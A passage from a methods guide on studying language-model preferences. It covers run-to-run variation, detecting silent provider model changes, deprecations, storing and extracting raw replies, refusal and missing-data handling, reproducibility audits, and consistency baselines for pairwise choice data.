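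Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement of the effect in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*. They ran five models ten times on eight multiple-choice tasks, at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed, and accuracy varied by up to 15 per cent between runs. When the prompt included worked examples, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs to 99.6 per cent of the questions in a logic task, but to only 50 per cent in college mathematics. Longer replies tended to be less consistent between runs. The models are old and the figures won't carry over to current ones, but hosts still process requests in batches, so answers can still vary.

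Atil and colleagues also ran Llama 3 8B on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, and its results were deterministic, like those of Blackwell and colleagues' local model. Local hosting helps, but Baltes and colleagues cite cases where self-hosted models with identical settings still gave different outputs.

Providers offer two partial aids, seeds and backend fingerprints. OpenAI says its seed parameter gives "(mostly) consistent output", but a seed controls only the random draws, not rounding. The backend fingerprint is a label that OpenAI attaches to a reply to identify the configuration that produced it. It changes often, and nobody can request an old one. It is most useful as a warning. If the fingerprint changes partway through the study, researchers can compare the replies from before and after the change.

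Even after researchers pin a hosted model, identical requests can get different responses, either because of ordinary variation or because the host changed something. Researchers have to measure the ordinary variation before they can recognise a change by the host.

### Eighteen months of GPT predictions

Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026), in *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, repeated one test on GPT models over 18 months, up to December 2025. The models were given a material's chemical formula and had to estimate its band gap, a property that determines how well the material conducts electricity. The prompts and materials stayed the same. For each model, the paper reports the average error and the largest deviation from that average.

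GPT-4's error differed from its average by at most 9 per cent, that of a fine-tuned GPT model (one with extra training on the task) by at most 13 per cent, and GPT-3.5's by at most 19 per cent. Venugopal and colleagues acknowledge that part of this may be ordinary variation rather than a change in the models. GPT-4o's error averaged 1.9 electronvolts, and at least one measurement differed from that by 43 per cent, or about 0.8 electronvolts.

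They attribute the GPT-4o shift to an endpoint change on 20 November 2024. OpenAI has a GPT-4o snapshot with that date, which suggests that the alias moved to it. But in *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a forum thread from June 2025 or later, a user's list shows `gpt-4o` still pointing to the 6 August 2024 snapshot. Either the alias moved and then moved back, or something else caused the shift. The results table lists the model only as "GPT-4o". A snapshot name beside each measurement would have made the cause much easier to find.

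Errors about materials are not preferences, but a change large enough to shift one set of answers this far could easily shift another.

### Detecting a silent change

Chauvin and colleagues detect changes in a model from its log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities it gives to possible tokens. These can reveal a change that doesn't show in the replies. If a model's probability of answering "A" falls from 95 to 80 per cent, every reply at temperature 0 is still "A", but the log probability drops from −0.05 to −0.22.

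Their test sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token of output, together with the log probabilities of the likeliest candidates. Because these numbers fluctuate, the test compares averages from two periods. If ā₁(t) is token t's average log probability in the first period and ā₂(t) its average in the second, the test statistic is

S = the mean of |ā₁(t) − ā₂(t)| over all the tokens observed.

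To test whether S is unusually large, the researchers shuffle the requests from both periods into two random groups, recalculate S and repeat this many times. If fewer than, say, 5 per cent of the shuffled values are as large as the original S, they conclude that something has changed. For the hourly monitoring they use a stricter rule, comparing each day with the next and flagging a change only when S is above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

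The method was compared with two others on 290 deliberately altered versions of five small open models. The detection score in the table is the probability that a test gives a higher value for an altered model than for an unaltered one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | What it compares | Detection score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities of one output token | 0.92 | $0.14 |
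| Algebra quiz | Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | Text of replies to 25 prompts | 0.67 | $146 |

The margins of error for the first two overall scores overlap, so the scores don't clearly favor either method, but log-probability tracking is clearly cheaper. It was also much better at detecting small changes. It reliably detected a change when about one weight in a thousand was missing, while the quiz did so only when about one in 16 was missing, and model equality testing only when half were.

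Of the 710 OpenRouter endpoints that responded, only 164 returned log probabilities. The test also can't distinguish a change in weights from a change in hardware.

Repeated control prompts work with any model. Suppose the researchers in the city study write 200 forced choices between cities that the main study doesn't use. Before collecting data, they ask each question once at temperature 0 and store the answers. They then ask all 200 again, and 196 answers (98 per cent) match the stored ones. After the main study's last request, they ask a third time, and 182 (91 per cent) match.

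The standard error of the difference between two proportions from 200 prompts each is

√(0.98 × 0.02 / 200 + 0.91 × 0.09 / 200) ≈ 0.0225.

The gap of 0.07 is therefore about three standard errors, which chance alone would rarely produce. This formula treats the two rounds as independent, although they use the same prompts. McNemar's test accounts for the pairing by counting only the prompts that matched in one round but not the other. With this test, the gap is between 3.0 and 3.7 standard errors, depending on how many prompts failed to match in both rounds.

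The early repeat is essential because its 98 per cent is the baseline for judging whether 91 per cent is low. A single repeat an hour later may still understate ordinary variation, since the model may be running on the same hardware under a similar load. Spreading the early repeats over several days is safer.

How often researchers should check depends on how many false alarms they can tolerate. With 30 daily checks and an alarm set at two standard errors below the starting rate, they have roughly a 50 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. At three standard errors, the chance is about 4 per cent. The check will also miss small changes. With 200 prompts and the usual 5 per cent significance level, it has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 98 to 92 per cent, but a much lower chance of detecting a fall to 96 per cent.

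The most useful control prompts are questions where the model moderately favours one answer, and a pilot at the default temperature can identify them. If the model overwhelmingly favours one answer, its responses will keep matching after a moderate change, and if the options are almost tied, its responses will fail to match even without a change.

### When the model changes or disappears

Researchers can limit the damage from a model change during the study by sending requests in random order. If they ask all the Lisbon-first questions in one week and all the Oslo-first questions in the next, a change between the two weeks will look like an order effect. If the order is random, a change affects every condition about equally. If the model changes after 60 per cent of the requests, the researchers will still have about six of the ten planned repeats for every pair in both orders. If they had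 worked through the pairs one by one, they would have no data for 40 per cent of the pairs.

When a check detects a possible change, researchers should pause and repeat the control prompts to rule out a fluke. Asking the host may not help. When Chauvin and colleagues contacted four hosts about suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those two, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

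If the alarm is confirmed, researchers shouldn't pool replies from before and after the change. They can score the earlier replies alone if there are enough of them, or start again and report both attempts. They should state in the preregistered plan which they will do.

Providers usually give notice before they retire a model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists a shutdown date with each announcement. For example, OpenAI announced on 3 June 2026 that it would shut down its Agent Builder product on 30 November. *Clarification needed*, another forum post, quotes a notice that sets 10 December 2026 as the shutdown date for four dated GPT-5 snapshots, including `GPT-5-2025-08-07`, which will have lasted about 16 months. The user who posted it wanted to know whether the alias `gpt-5-mini` would survive the snapshot behind it. If an alias does survive, a script that uses it will keep running and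 collect answers from a different model. A script that names the retired snapshot will stop with an error, which is much better for a study.

Commercial hosts can withdraw open-weight models soon after a study uses them. Sarkar tested how reliably eight such models extracted the structure of a prompt, and finished measuring on 11 June 2026. The host withdrew four of the eight on 15 July. When Sarkar checked on 17 August, ten of the 15 models named in the study were gone. Other researchers can still run published copies of open weights, but they can't confirm that these match what the host was serving in June. Sarkar could continue the analysis only because 293 raw outputs had survived.

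Before starting, researchers should look up the model's shutdown date and leave enough time before it for a second wave of the study and for other teams to repeat the work. If they also include an open-weight model that they run themselves, other teams can still try to repeat at least one result after a provider withdraws its model.

If a retirement notice arrives during the study, the most useful response is to ask the old model and its successor the same questions while both are available, to show how much of any later difference comes from the switch. The request may need to change along with the model name. With GPT-6.2, for instance, OpenAI changed how its API handles the field for standing instructions, so an old script could give the new model different input. Researchers should check the migration notes and run the control prompts on the successor before collecting data from it. They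 should attribute the old model's score only to the old snapshot and its dates, even if the provider calls the new model a direct replacement.

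## Storing raw responses and accounting for missing answers

Once a provider withdraws a model, the saved replies are the only evidence of what it chose. To be useful, each reply needs to be stored with the request that produced it and a note of anything that went wrong.

### One record for every request

The collection script should save each reply as soon as it arrives. The table shows one invented record from the city study.

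| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Call | Pair 17, Oslo first, repeat 4 |
| Exact request | "Which of these cities would you rather visit for a week? A: Oslo. B: Lisbon. Reply with the letter only." No system prompt. |
| Model requested | `example-model-2026-05-01` |
| Model returned | `example-model-2026-05-01` |
| Settings | Temperature 1, top-p 1, reasoning off, limit of 200 tokens |
| Time | 5 October 2026, 14:03:22 UTC; reply after 1.2 seconds |
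| Full reply | "My answer is B, though Oslo is lovely too." |
| Finish reason | Stop |
| Tokens | 34 in, 12 out |
| Error | None |
| Attempt | 1 |
| Extracted answer | Invalid (extraction code version `3f9a2c1`) |

The stored request should be the text as sent, not the template behind it, because a faulty template might print Lisbon twice. The finish reason is the host's label for why the reply ended. "Stop" means the model ended the reply, and "length" means the reply reached the token limit. Without this label, a short reply and a truncated one can look the same.

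The reply in the table favours Lisbon, but the plan allows only single-letter answers, so the script marks it invalid and sends the question again. The script saves the second attempt as a new record instead of overwriting the first. The extracted answer belongs in a separate file, linked to the raw record by the name of the call, so the raw record never changes.

Researchers have to save raw responses from the first request. Sarkar began saving them after testing one of the eight models, and had to leave that model out of a later analysis of how the responses differed.

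### Extracting the answers

If the collection script saves only the answer letter from each reply, any misreading is permanent. Researchers can avoid this by saving the full replies and extracting the letters with a separate program, which they can correct and rerun without querying the model again.

Search patterns can easily misread replies. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) prints the patterns it used to find the letter in multiple-choice replies. The first pattern takes the letter that follows the word "answer", which in "My answer is B" is the "i" of "is". This error may never have affected a score, because a language model also read each reply and its result overrode the patterns. But a model used this way also needs to be pinned to a specific version, and the study names it only as `gpt-4o-mini`, an alias that can refer to different versions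 over time.

Ratings cause a similar problem. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) collected every number in a reply that fell on the rating scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, the reply "From 1 to 7, I'd say 5" contains three such numbers, so the code needs a rule for choosing one.

To know how often an extractor is wrong, researchers have to compare its results with those of people who have read the same replies. Counting the replies it couldn't read is not enough, because it can also misread replies. *Macaron* (2026), a test of reasoning in several languages, reports both kinds of failure. For Llama 3.1 8B, the software found no answer in 0.14 per cent of cases, but it marked 1.27 per cent wrong even though the reply contained the correct answer. A count of unreadable replies would therefore leave out about nine in ten of the two kinds of failure combined. Both rates were close to zero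 for most of the other models.

*EuroLLM-22B* (2026) offers a workable design for the comparison. Human annotators judged 100 randomly chosen replies from each of three models on each of four tasks, 1,200 in all, and the researchers correlated these judgements with the results of two automated methods. But a correlation doesn't show the direction of the errors, which matters in a preference study because an extractor that reads hedged replies as "A" would make the model appear to have a position bias that it doesn't have. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026), which used language models to extract information from research papers, does report the direction. Almost all the errors were false positives when the results were checked against 110 papers annotated by hand.

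In the city study, two people could code 300 replies drawn at random from both orders, without seeing the extractor's output. If the extractor made no mistakes in those 300, its error rate is probably below 1 per cent. The coders should also read a sample of the replies it rejected, and the researchers should list any errors by option and by order.

### A false effect that only the raw text revealed

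Reading raw text can also expose a fault in the study itself. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026), three language models judged pairs of answers, one true and one false. DeepSeek, one of the judges, had written the Turkish answers. Another judge, GLM, had a selection accuracy of 0.64 on the Turkish pairs and 0.96 on an English test.

By reading the answers, Ballı traced the gap to a token limit in the script. The gap had appeared with 50 pairs and again with 500, and it had disappeared when Gemini, the third judge, wrote the answers instead, which suggested that GLM had trouble with one particular writer. But none of the false answers was well formed, and 81 per cent were the beginning of a polite opening phrase such as "of course". The script had used the same limit of five tokens for judging, where the reply is one letter, and for writing, where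 it is a paragraph. With a limit of 300 tokens for writing, GLM's accuracy rose to 1.00.

Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 raw items per condition before computing any statistics. If a share p of the items is faulty, the number a researcher must read to see at least one faulty item with confidence C is

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

To have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one faulty item, a researcher needs to check 13 randomly chosen items if 30 per cent are faulty, 44 if 10 per cent are, and 459 if 1 per cent are. Reading twenty replies will therefore usually reveal a broken condition, but not an extractor that misreads one reply in a hundred.

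### Recomputing, rerunning and replicating

People use "reproducible" for three different things.

| Check | What another team does | What it needs | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputing | Runs the analysis on the stored replies | The replies and the code | Whether the published numbers follow from the data |
| Rerunning | Sends the same requests again | The prompts, the settings and a working model | Whether the model still answers this way |
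| Replicating | Writes new questions and collects new answers | A clear account of the claim and the method | Whether the finding holds beyond the original questions |

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) calls a result reproducible if an independent group gets it using the original authors' materials, and replicable if the group gets it using materials it developed itself. Recomputing and rerunning both count as reproducibility under this definition, so researchers should state which of them their paper makes possible.

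Stored responses only let readers recompute the results. They can't show that the model would give the same answers today, or that it ever gave them, since someone could have edited the file.

Recomputing results from stored replies is still valuable. Ballı released a log of about 17,800 calls, with scripts that can read the replies from the log instead of calling the models, so anyone can regenerate every reported number at no cost. Ballı's cache looks up each reply by judge and prompt. If a preference study used the same lookup and asked a question ten times, it would send one request and then reuse the stored reply nine times, so repeat agreement would always be 100 per cent. Its lookup must therefore also include the repeat number.

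Stored data also let researchers check how much a result depends on their own choices. Sarkar had tested some prompts in more than one round and needed a rule for which round to count. Under one rule, repeated runs agreed perfectly for 27.6 per cent of prompt-model combinations. Under another, equally defensible rule, the figure was 20.5 per cent, and the results for four of the eight models changed.

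### An audit of studies that used OpenAI models

Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) found rerunning much harder when they tried it on papers from two 2024 conferences (*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*). Baltes and colleagues cite this audit's finding that five of 18 studies were runnable.

| Stage | Studies |
|---|---|
| Experiments with language models | 85 |
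| Used OpenAI models | 69 |
| Also seemed to provide complete code and data | 18 |
| Complete enough to run | 5 |
| Partly reproduced | 2 |
| Fully reproduced | 0 |

They ran each of the five studies up to 30 times, or until the cost reached $500. They counted a published figure as reproducible if it fell within a 95 per cent interval calculated from their own runs.

The worst mismatch was in a study of how well models translate code between programming languages. The original paper reported an average success rate of 79.9 per cent for translations from Python, but the highest rate in 15 reruns was 56 per cent. The paper hadn't given an exact version of GPT-4, so the auditors used `gpt-4-0613`, which may not have been the same model. Anyone with the original replies could score them again. A result near 79.9 per cent would suggest that the mismatch came from a change in the model or the settings,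 while a much lower one would suggest that it came from the original scoring.

Some of the successful reproductions are also weak. In one of the two partly reproduced studies, a measure of precision ranged from 50 to 82 per cent over 30 runs of the same configuration. When results vary this much, a published figure can count as reproduced even though the match provides little information.

Of the 18 studies, six had missing files, six had problems with software versions, five had faults in the code and five were affected by withdrawn models. Most of the obstacles were therefore unrelated to language models. About a year after the conferences, half of the papers with an ACM badge for reusable materials no longer met the badge's requirements. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025), an analysis of 640 papers, likewise concludes that such badges don't consistently guarantee that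 the code will run.

These are software engineering papers, and Angermeir and colleagues looked at only one provider, so the rate for preference studies could differ. But a missing file is just as likely in any field. Before publishing, researchers should ask a colleague to run the whole package on a clean computer, starting from the raw replies.

### Refusals, truncation and malformed replies

Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown and free time, in five question formats, and classified every response before scoring any. The table gives the results as percentages of the calls that should have produced a score.

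| Model | Usable | Refused | Malformed | Other failure | Hit token limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 99.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 98.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.1 | 0.3 | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.3 | 18.4 | 14.7 | 3.6 | 0.1 |
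| Hermes 3 70B | 37.1 | 1.3 | 54.3 | 7.2 | 32.4 |

"Other failure" combines deflections, hedged answers and technical errors. The last column overlaps with the others because a reply can reach the limit and still contain a readable answer.

Many answers from Claude and Hermes were missing, but for different reasons. Claude often refused, which is a finding about how it responds to such questions. Hermes kept reaching the token limit, which reflects the set-up more than the model, and Hung proposes a higher limit for the next study. A single "missing" category would have hidden this difference. Both models had earlier passed a 50-question screening test that required them to engage with at least half the questions, so a pilot with a lenient threshold gives little protection against missing answers.

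The share of usable replies also depended on the question format. When Hung asked for an exchange rate between two outcomes, 71.9 per cent of the replies were usable, compared with 92.3 per cent for a format that described intensities in words. Researchers therefore can't use the refusal rate from one format as an estimate for another. Usable replies can also be uninformative. Claude answered exactly zero on every exchange-rate item that Hung could score, so those answers can't be used to rank the outcomes.

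Hung combined the replies into 3,000 scores, of which 158 (5.3 per cent) were missing. Most of the missing scores came from two models. Hermes lacked 30.4 per cent of its scores and Claude 10.4 per cent, which leaves about five missing scores for Llama and none for the other models. The variance analysis needed a complete set, so Hung had to drop all three models, and the result describes only the five that almost always answered.

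Hung had also decided in advance not to count answers given in the first line of truncated replies, because such replies had been off-task in the pilot. Including those answers in a separate calculation changed the main estimate by only 0.003. Setting the rule first and then reporting the result under the alternative is a good way to handle a choice with no obvious right answer.

### What dropping and retrying do to the sample

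Dropping failed replies is safe only if the failures are unrelated to the answers, a condition statisticians call "missing completely at random". *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) treats the gaps in its questionnaire data as equivalent to this, because they depended on an item's position in the questionnaire and not on the response. If the failures depend on something recorded, such as the option order, researchers can correct for them. If they depend on the missing answer itself, for instance because the model refuses whenever two options are close, researchers can't correct for them without further assumptions.

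Refusals in preference studies are unlikely to be random, because they tend to depend on what the question asks. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* found replies in which a model declined to make a hiring decision. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which compares models' values with those of Europeans, left out of its main analysis every question that at least one model refused completely. One of these asked where the respondent stood between left and right, and another asked how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment. People also declined to answer these two questions most often. One model's refusal thus removed a contentious question for all the models, and the remaining questions were probably easier to answer than the full set.

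Dropping refusals can also lift a consistency score over the pass mark. Suppose the model in the city study refuses 60 of the 240 fitted pairs outright, and the same city wins in both orders for 153 of the other 180. The score is 0.85, above the pass mark of 0.80, if the researchers leave out the refused pairs, but 0.64 if they count them as failures. The plan allows no score when a quarter of the answers are missing, so the researchers don't have to make this choice. A lax limit would not prevent the problem. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) required only 10 per cent valid responses per question. All its questions passed, but the rule would have admitted a question with 90 per cent of its replies unusable.

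For a single pair, researchers can show how much the result depends on missing answers by calculating the lowest and highest possible shares. If 20 replies contain 9 for Lisbon, 3 for Oslo and 8 refusals, Lisbon's share is 75 per cent of the valid answers. It would be 45 per cent if all eight refusals had been for Oslo, and 85 per cent if they had all been for Lisbon. A refusal doesn't conceal a choice of city, but a range this wide shows that the 75 per cent describes only the replies in which the model chose one.

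Retrying until the model answers is worse than dropping the failed attempts, because it removes the evidence that answers were missing. Suppose that for one pair a model refuses 90 per cent of the time, picks Lisbon 9 per cent of the time and picks Oslo 1 per cent of the time. A script that keeps asking will need about ten requests per answer, but will eventually collect all 20 answers, about 90 per cent of them Lisbon. The results will then show a strong preference and no missing data, although the model usually refused. Dropping the refusals from 20 requests would give the same 90 per cent on average, but from only about two answers, and a reader could see that the rest were missing.

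Even with the single retry in the city plan, the share of missing answers understates how often the model refuses. If a model refuses one request in five, and the retry is independent of the first attempt, only 4 per cent of the answers will be missing (0.2 × 0.2), which is within the plan's limit of 5 per cent. Researchers should therefore also report the failure rate on first attempts, and preferably apply the limit to that rate.

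How to handle a missing answer depends on why it is missing. If a network error prevented a reply, the script can resend the request and log both attempts. If replies hit the token limit, researchers should raise the limit and rerun the whole condition, since replacing only the truncated replies would mix two settings. If a malformed reply contains a clear answer, researchers may be justified in improving the extractor, provided they also report the score from the old extractor. Researchers should keep refusals in the data and label them as refusals.

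### Releasing the responses

Baltes and colleagues recommend publishing the full prompts and responses wherever privacy and confidentiality allow, preferably in an open format with a documented structure. They note that conversations with a model are often easier to share than interviews with people. The files should go to an archive that promises permanent access. In the audit by Angermeir and colleagues, one badged paper's materials were no longer available because the repository had expired.

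Researchers who release raw responses may still have to follow other people's terms. AIMS's *Preference Dissection*, a Stanford dataset of the choices that 32 AI judges made between pairs of replies, covers 5,239 items and includes the individual responses. Its licence allows non-commercial use with attribution, leaves the original model outputs under their existing terms, and forbids users to re-identify people. Researchers who collect their own data should save a copy of the provider's terms in force on the collection dates and check whether they restrict publication or later use of the outputs.

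Before release, researchers should remove access keys and account details from the saved requests. If the prompts describe real people, Baltes and colleagues require researchers to anonymise the identifying details and mark every change. Researchers should keep the original files in restricted storage and publish their hashes, so that an auditor with permission can confirm that nothing else has changed. If a reply is too sensitive to publish even when edited, they can release the rest of its record, including the finish reason, the type of failure and the extracted answer. Outsiders can then recompute the score, but they have to trust that the answers were extracted correctly.

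## Scoring consistency against a baseline

Researchers can compute several consistency scores from the stored replies in the city study, but a score is hard to interpret until they know what a model without preferences would score. They can estimate this with a null model, a rule for producing answers that lacks the property being tested. In the simplest null model, a fair coin flip decides each reply. The table shows what this null model would score in the city study, with ten replies in each order.

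| Score | What it measures | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat agreement | How often two replies to the same question match | 0.50 |
| Majority share | Average share of a pair's 20 replies that go to the more popular city | 0.59 |
| Order agreement | Share of pairs in which the same city wins most replies in both orders | 0.28 |
| Cycle share | Share of triples of cities in which the majority choices form a cycle | 0.25 |
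| Held-out accuracy | Share of held-out pairs whose winner the fitted ranking predicts | 0.50 |

### Repeat agreement and order agreement

If a model gives one answer k times in n replies to a question, the share of matching pairs of replies is

[k(k − 1) + (n − k)(n − k − 1)] / [n(n − 1)].

Seven As and three Bs give (42 + 6) / 90, or 0.53. The study's repeat agreement is the average of this figure over all its questions.

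Some studies report the majority share instead, which would be 0.70 for the same replies. It can't fall below 0.50, and random answers score higher than that on average because researchers identify the favourite only after seeing the replies. Mazeika and colleagues, who call this score "average confidence", simulated a model that answers at random. It scored 58.7 per cent with 20 replies per pair, almost exactly the calculated value. GPT-4o's 90.3 per cent is therefore about 32 points above chance, rather than the 40 points implied by a 50 per cent baseline.

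A pass mark for each question also needs a baseline. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked models each factual multiple-choice question ten times and called an answer consistent if at least nine replies matched. Llama 3 8B was consistent on 53 per cent of general-knowledge questions at a temperature of 0.3, but on only 11 per cent at 1.0. For the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, the share fell only from 98 to 94 per cent.

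These questions had four options, so a model that guessed at random would pass about once in 8,500 questions. With two options, as in a forced choice, it would pass about once in 47. Pinhanez and colleagues treat the rule as equivalent to giving the same answer 99 per cent of the time, but a model that does so only 90 per cent of the time would still pass on 74 per cent of questions.

The coin's score for order agreement depends on the number of repeats. It would be 0.50 with one reply in each order, but it falls to 0.28 with ten because the city plan counts ties as failures. A habit of favouring one letter lowers the score further. For example, a model with no preference between cities that answers "A" 70 per cent of the time would score about 0.08. Indifference alone would therefore produce a score near 0.28, and a score well below that suggests a position habit.

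### Cycles and coin flips

Three options make three pairs, and each pair can go either way, so there are eight possible patterns of choices. Six of them are consistent with a ranking of the options. The other two are cycles, one with A over B, B over C and C over A, and the other with each choice reversed. If a fair coin decides each choice, all eight patterns are equally likely, so a quarter of triples will be cycles on average.

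The 25 cities form 2,300 triples. Scoring must exclude the held-out pairs, so only about 1,175 of these triples will have all three pairs available. Choosing by coin flip would produce about 294 cycles among them.

A cycle share is easy to misread because its scale doesn't run from 0 to 100 per cent. With an odd number n of options and every pair included, the largest possible share is

(n + 1) / [4(n − 2)],

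which is about 28 per cent for 25 options. Random choices are thus close to the worst possible result. A cycle share of 5 per cent may sound like 95 per cent coherence, but it is a fifth of what a coin produces.

Some studies use an all-or-nothing score, in which a single contradiction fails the whole test. PrefGraph's *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*, part of the documentation for a software package, reports using this kind of score with GPT-4o-mini. The model chose between workplace actions, such as rejecting a job applicant or arranging a phone interview. Each test presented five actions in ten pairs and five sets of three. At temperature 0, the model passed between 74 and 92 per cent of the tests, depending on the type of task.

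According to the documentation, a pass rate of 74 per cent is hard to interpret without a human baseline. A null model helps a little. Random choices would pass about one test in 2,000, so the result is far above chance. A model that followed a fixed ranking but made random errors on 2 per cent of questions would pass roughly 74 per cent of the tests, so a few such errors might be enough to explain the failures.

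Random variation between replies doesn't seem to explain most of the inconsistency. At a temperature of 0.7, only 8 to 12 per cent of the question sets received mixed answers over 20 repeats. The model often contradicted itself across questions while answering each one the same way every time, which measuring agreement between repeats can't detect. In one case, the model preferred a phone interview to putting the application on hold, but when PrefGraph added the option of automatic rejection, the model chose to put the application on hold.

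### The Bradley–Terry and Thurstonian formulas

Counting cycles uses only the winner of each pair. Fitted preference models also use how often it wins. The Bradley–Terry formula is often written with the logarithms of the strengths:

P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ(X) − θ(Y))).

Here e is the constant 2.718…, and θ(X) and θ(Y) are the natural logarithms of the two strengths. Only the gap between these logarithms matters. A gap of 0 gives 50 per cent, 1 gives 73 per cent and 2 gives 88 per cent.

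A Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, treats an option's value as varying from one comparison to the next. Each time, it draws a value for each option from that option's bell curve, and the higher value wins. This gives

P(X over Y) = Φ( (μ(X) − μ(Y)) / √(σ²(X) + σ²(Y)) ).

Here μ(X) is X's average value and σ²(X) is its variance, which measures how widely the value varies. Φ(z), the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, converts the result into a probability. If X's average is 1 above Y's, X wins 76 per cent of the time when both variances are 1, and 99 per cent of the time when both are 0.1.

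The Bradley–Terry model gives every option the same amount of noise, while the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted gives each option its own variance. This difference matters when comparing their results with those of Chawla, Thompson and Young.

Goodness of fit measures how closely such a model matches the choices. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the language model usually picked the option with the higher fitted strength. Researchers should calculate it on held-out pairs, because a fit can partly reflect noise. A Bradley–Terry ranking fitted to one coin flip for each of the 300 city pairs would agree with about 62 per cent of those flips, but would predict new flips correctly only half the time.

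Accuracy does not measure how often the favourite wins. If the fitted model predicts that an option will win 90 per cent of the time and it wins 60 per cent, the prediction still counts as correct. Mean squared error is the average of the squared gaps between predicted and observed shares, and the squared gap for this pair is 0.3², or 0.09.

### A contradiction without a cycle

Choice rates can contradict the Bradley–Terry model without forming a cycle. Suppose an AI model picks A over B 80 per cent of the time and B over C 70 per cent of the time. The odds are 4 to 1 for A over B and 7 to 3 for B over C. Bradley–Terry multiplies them, which gives 28 to 3 for A over C, or about 90 per cent. If the AI model picks A over C only 60 per cent of the time, neither a cycle count nor accuracy will detect the mismatch, because the ranking A, B, C still predicts all three winners.

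Strong stochastic transitivity does detect the problem. It requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A's win rate against C is at least the higher of those two win rates. Here A should beat C at least 80 per cent of the time, but it wins 60 per cent, which is 20 percentage points too low.

This rule holds for every model in which the choice depends only on the gap between two strengths, whatever the formula, because the gap between A and C is at least as large as the gap between A and B or between B and C. It need not hold for a Thurstonian model with separate variances. If A and B have standard deviations (the square roots of the variances) of 0.1 and C has one of 1, the same 80 and 70 per cent are compatible with A beating C only 74 per cent of the time. But even under this model, A must beat C at least 70 per cent of the time, the smaller of the two shares. The observed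 60 per cent is therefore inconsistent with both kinds of model.

A shortfall in the data can also arise by chance. If A's true share against C were 80 per cent, ten replies would still contain six or fewer for A about 12 per cent of the time. Among more than a thousand triples, many will show a shortfall by chance alone.

Researchers therefore need a second null model, in which the choices come from a single noisy ranking. In the city study, they can fit a Bradley–Terry model, use it to simulate 1,000 complete sets of replies, and calculate the cycle share and average shortfall for each set. Suppose the real data have a cycle share of 3 per cent, while almost all the simulated sets fall between 0.5 and 1.5 per cent. The AI model's choices are far from random, since random choices would give 25 per cent, but they contain more cycles than one noisy ranking of this form would produce.

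### 500 outcomes and 23 models

Mazeika and colleagues asked 18 open-source and five proprietary models to choose between possible events, using a set of 500 short descriptions. Some events concerned the model itself, such as receiving a kayak or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, and others concerned the world, such as a 10 per cent fall in global poverty or a devastating asteroid impact. The forced-choice question was "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?"

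The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, and by default the researchers asked about roughly 9,000 of them. They began with a random selection in which every outcome appeared equally often. They then fitted a Thurstonian model to the answers, chose more pairs whose outcomes had close fitted averages and had appeared in few comparisons, refitted the model, and repeated the process. For each pair, they collected ten replies with the outcomes in each order and pooled them.

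The share of cycles fell steeply as models became more capable, to below 1 per cent for the largest. The fitted strengths also predicted held-out pairs more accurately as capability rose. Their accuracy was 92.0 per cent for GPT-4o, compared with 50.3 per cent for the simulated model that answered at random. This is strong evidence that the choices of large models are not arbitrary.

Mazeika and colleagues give the cycle rates as logarithms, −1.61 for GPT-4o and −0.484 for the random model, which makes them harder to interpret. In base 10, these correspond to about 2.5 and 33 per cent, but coin flips should produce 25 per cent, and no common base gives that figure. It is therefore safer to use the two numbers to compare GPT-4o with the random model than to treat them as exact cycle rates.

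A model can also get results this good without a detailed ranking. For example, a model might sort the 500 outcomes into five equal tiers, from terrible to excellent. It always picks the outcome in the higher tier and flips a coin when both are in the same tier. Three outcomes can form a cycle only if they all share a tier, which happens in about 4 per cent of triples. A quarter of those are cycles, so just under 1 per cent of all triples are. Because about 80 per cent of pairs span two tiers, a model fitted to these choices would correctly predict the choice in about 90 per cent of randomly chosen held-out pairs. The average confidence would be about 92 per cent.

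GPT-4o's accuracy and confidence are both within two points of these figures. A coarse sorting of outcomes into tiers can therefore produce scores similar to GPT-4o's, though this doesn't show that GPT-4o uses tiers. Tiers still put outcomes in order, so the example doesn't undermine the claim that the choices have structure, but it weakens claims about small differences in fitted strength between neighbouring outcomes.

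Consistency scores also depend on the choice of outcomes. A list that includes both an asteroid disaster and a kayak contains many easy pairs, which raise every consistency score. A list of twenty-five similar cities would be a harder test. Two models' scores are therefore comparable only when both models have answered the same questions.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that pooling the two orders markedly improved held-out accuracy for many models. They take this as strong evidence that a model that always answers "A" is indifferent between the options, but pooling cancels a position bias whatever its cause.

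### Seven models and four tasks

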